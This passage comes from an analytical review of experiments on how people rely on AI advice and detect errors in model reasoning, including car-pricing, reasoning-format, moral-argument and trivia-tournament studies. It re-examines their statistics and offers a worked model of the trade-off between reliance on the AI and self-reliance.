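The paper counts every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, so the improvement it reports in appropriate reliance is the 3-point rise in accuracy. This rise passed the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025), although the two-sided confidence interval just reaches zero. If people had agreed with the AI more often, equally for right and wrong advice, accuracy would have risen by about 2 points. Better judgement of the advice would then account for the remaining 1 point or so, but the paper's own test of judgement, described earlier, found no significant improvement. Both groups would have been much more accurate if they had copied the AI every time.

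Some participants saw the AI's overall advice along with two separate assessments of the car, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. This agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing.

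The explanations gave little help with conflicts. Each separate explanation covered only its own evidence, and the instructions for the combined explanation banned wording that would reveal a disagreement. As in the hiring experiment, participants read a case for the AI's answer that left out most of the reasons to doubt it.

In the statistical model, each standard deviation of self-rated car knowledge was associated with about 4 more rejections per 100 pieces of wrong advice (p = 0.025). But someone who knows cars would price more of them correctly without any AI, and a one-stage trial records that as rejecting wrong advice. The statistical model also includes knowledge only as a control variable, so it doesn't test whether the effect of explanations depends on expertise.

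### Finding errors in written steps

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked people to check the reasoning itself. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual question-answering and logic, and present each solution in six formats. They kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then inserted one error into some of the solutions. The 50 participants, recruited through university classes, each checked one problem in all six formats. For each version, they chose the step with an error, or answered that there was no error or that they couldn't tell.

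A false alarm in this study means reporting an error in a correct solution. (In the earlier signal-detection analysis, it meant switching to wrong advice.)

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
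| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats, although plain steps are better for checking. The preference is weak, since the plan format beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11. The evidence on false alarms is also weak. The percentages are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 correct solutions for plain steps and 5 in 24 for subproblems, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24 by Fisher's exact test).

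The results for finding the faulty step are stronger. The percentages are consistent with people finding 21 of 22 errors with plain steps and 12 of 21 with a plan, which gives p = 0.004 if we treat the answers as independent. People also found 90.5% of the errors with subproblems. They named this format most often as the one that helped them locate errors, so their opinion was better founded than the format's false-alarm rate alone would suggest.

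However, comparisons between formats are not entirely fair. For the factual questions, the researchers inserted errors only into the subproblem and template formats, so the rates for those formats come from a different mix of problems. Each participant also saw the same problem six times, so a correct version could reveal the error in another. People who see only one version would probably find fewer errors.

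Participants also rated how much they would rely on the reasoning, and plain steps scored highest, at 4.04 out of 5. These ratings came from a separate problem with no inserted errors, so they can't show whether people rely less on reasoning that is wrong. The study also didn't compare experts with novices, and it collected technical background only to describe the sample.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested less obvious errors on a larger sample. They took 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and used a model to generate arguments that the behaviour in each one was morally acceptable or unacceptable. Some arguments were sound, while others left out an important step, contained a contradiction, or included invented details. Each of 800 online workers saw one argument, said whether it contained a factual or logical error, and then rated their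 agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Argument | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed about 60% of the omissions, which were also the most common type of error when the researchers examined ordinary model output.

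Park and colleagues conclude that people trust a model when they agree with its verdict, whatever the flaws in its reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), but both were lower among people who reported an error, and trust fell by about a point when the argument contained a contradiction or an invented claim. This is consistent with people discounting an argument when they notice a flaw. Many people didn't notice the flaws, however, which seems to be the bigger problem.

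The researchers also varied the tone of the arguments, using words such as "perhaps" in some and "definitely" in others. A confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 40%, while agreement and trust hardly changed. If 66% of people would have reported an error when the tone was neutral, about 54% would when it was confident. Park and colleagues describe this as less scrutiny. But the estimate combines sound and flawed arguments, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors whether or not the argument contained one. To separate these explanations, we would need the effect of tone on sound arguments alone.

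### From finding an error to deciding better

Finding an error in a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision, because flawed reasoning can reach the right answer. In the moral-judgement study, half of the verdicts matched the benchmark's label for each kind of error. A person who noticed a contradiction but still agreed with a right verdict had made no mistake, although by the study's standard people should discount flawed reasoning. Half of the sound arguments supported a verdict that was wrong according to the benchmark, so some of the false alarms may have come from people who objected to the conclusion.

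Even when an error makes the answer wrong, finding it may not reveal the right answer. On a yes/no question, the other answer must be right, but on an arithmetic problem the person still has to redo the calculation. An expert who has already solved the problem may also reject a wrong answer without reading the steps, and so would do badly at locating errors but well at making decisions. Both studies also asked people to look for errors, which few users are asked to do in ordinary work.

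The worked example shows how the two outcomes could be connected. Suppose the AI's 20 wrong answers all come with flawed reasoning and its 80 right answers all come with sound reasoning. When people disagree with the AI, they check its reasoning, keep their own answer if they think they have found an error, and otherwise switch to the AI's. Under this rule, RSR equals the share of errors found, and RAIR equals 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The next table applies the rule to rates from the two studies. In its first three rows, an error counts as found only if people chose the right step.

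| Rates taken from | Errors found | False alarms | Novices' accuracy | Experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 89.0 | 96.6 |
| Subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 84.2 | 94.6 |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 80.7 | 88.7 |
| Missing steps in moral arguments | 39.4% | 15.5% | 79.8 | 85.9 |

Novices score far above their unaided 60 in every row. Experts score 90 alone but do worse with the AI in the last two rows, although they find errors exactly as well as novices do. Under the rule, they switch to the AI's answer whenever they find nothing wrong with its reasoning, and they miss too many errors for that to be sensible. Two groups with the same error-finding skill can therefore get opposite results from using the AI, depending on what people do when the reasoning looks sound.

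Under this rule, reducing false alarms raises relative AI reliance (RAIR), which mainly helps novices, while reducing missed errors raises relative self-reliance (RSR), which helps experts more.

### The skill gap in the trivia tournaments

Of the five studies, only the trivia study reports a difference between more and less skilled people in how well they used the AI. Gor and colleagues write that high-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill players, with a "gap" of 8% compared with 22%, which they consider consistent with expertise affecting how people use AI. They don't define the gap or report a version adjusted for unaided accuracy.

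This seems at odds with the paper's finding of no clear link between a team's skill at trivia and its skill at using the AIs. Teams of middling ability best balanced over-reliance and under-reliance, while one strong team relied on the AI too little and one weak team relied on it too much. According to the introduction, high-skill teams were particularly likely to stick with a wrong answer when one of their two AIs agreed with it.

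Whether the skill difference would remain after adjustment depends partly on what the gap measures. If it is the difference between confidence and accuracy, players who always claimed to be certain would have a gap of 8 percentage points if they were right 92% of the time and 22 points if they were right 78% of the time, so the stronger players would seem better calibrated only because they knew more answers.

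The gap could instead be the share of questions that people got wrong even though they or the AI initially had the right answer. In the worked example, novices fail to correct 16 of every 100 answers and change 3 from right to wrong, or 19%. Experts fail to correct 4 and change 4.5 from right to wrong, or 8.5%. These figures are close to the reported 22% and 8%, but the experts and novices in the example respond to advice in the same way. Without adjustment, a difference of this size is therefore not evidence that skilled players used the AI better.

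The published counts are not enough to make the adjustment. The paper reports 998 opportunities for the AI to help, but if 42.8% of the 1,440 responses were right at first, only about 820 were wrong, so 998 can't be the denominator for RAIR. RSR is easier to approximate. In 62 cases, a team's first answer was right but neither AI supported it, and in 8 of those the team switched to a wrong answer. That suggests an RSR of about 0.87 for all teams together, but the paper doesn't break these cases down by skill.

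Adjusting for unaided accuracy would not account for differences between the teams' AI partners. Before most rounds of the in-person tournament, teams took turns choosing their AI partners, and the lowest-scoring team chose first. Weaker teams could therefore have had better advice, which would change how often they should have followed it.

The tournaments also had no condition without explanations, so they can't show whether the explanations helped. Teams seem to have rarely used them. An observer who watched recordings of the matches attributed only 30 of 682 revised answers mainly to an explanation, and 25 of those 30 were right. More than half of the revisions followed an answer on which both AIs agreed. When teams chose between two explanations, quotation marks were the best single predictor of their choice, although they were a weak sign that the answer was right.

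Gor and colleagues have released the full dataset, including the teams' first answers, the AIs' answers and the final answers. Anyone could use it to calculate RAIR and RSR for each team and compare them with the team's unaided accuracy.
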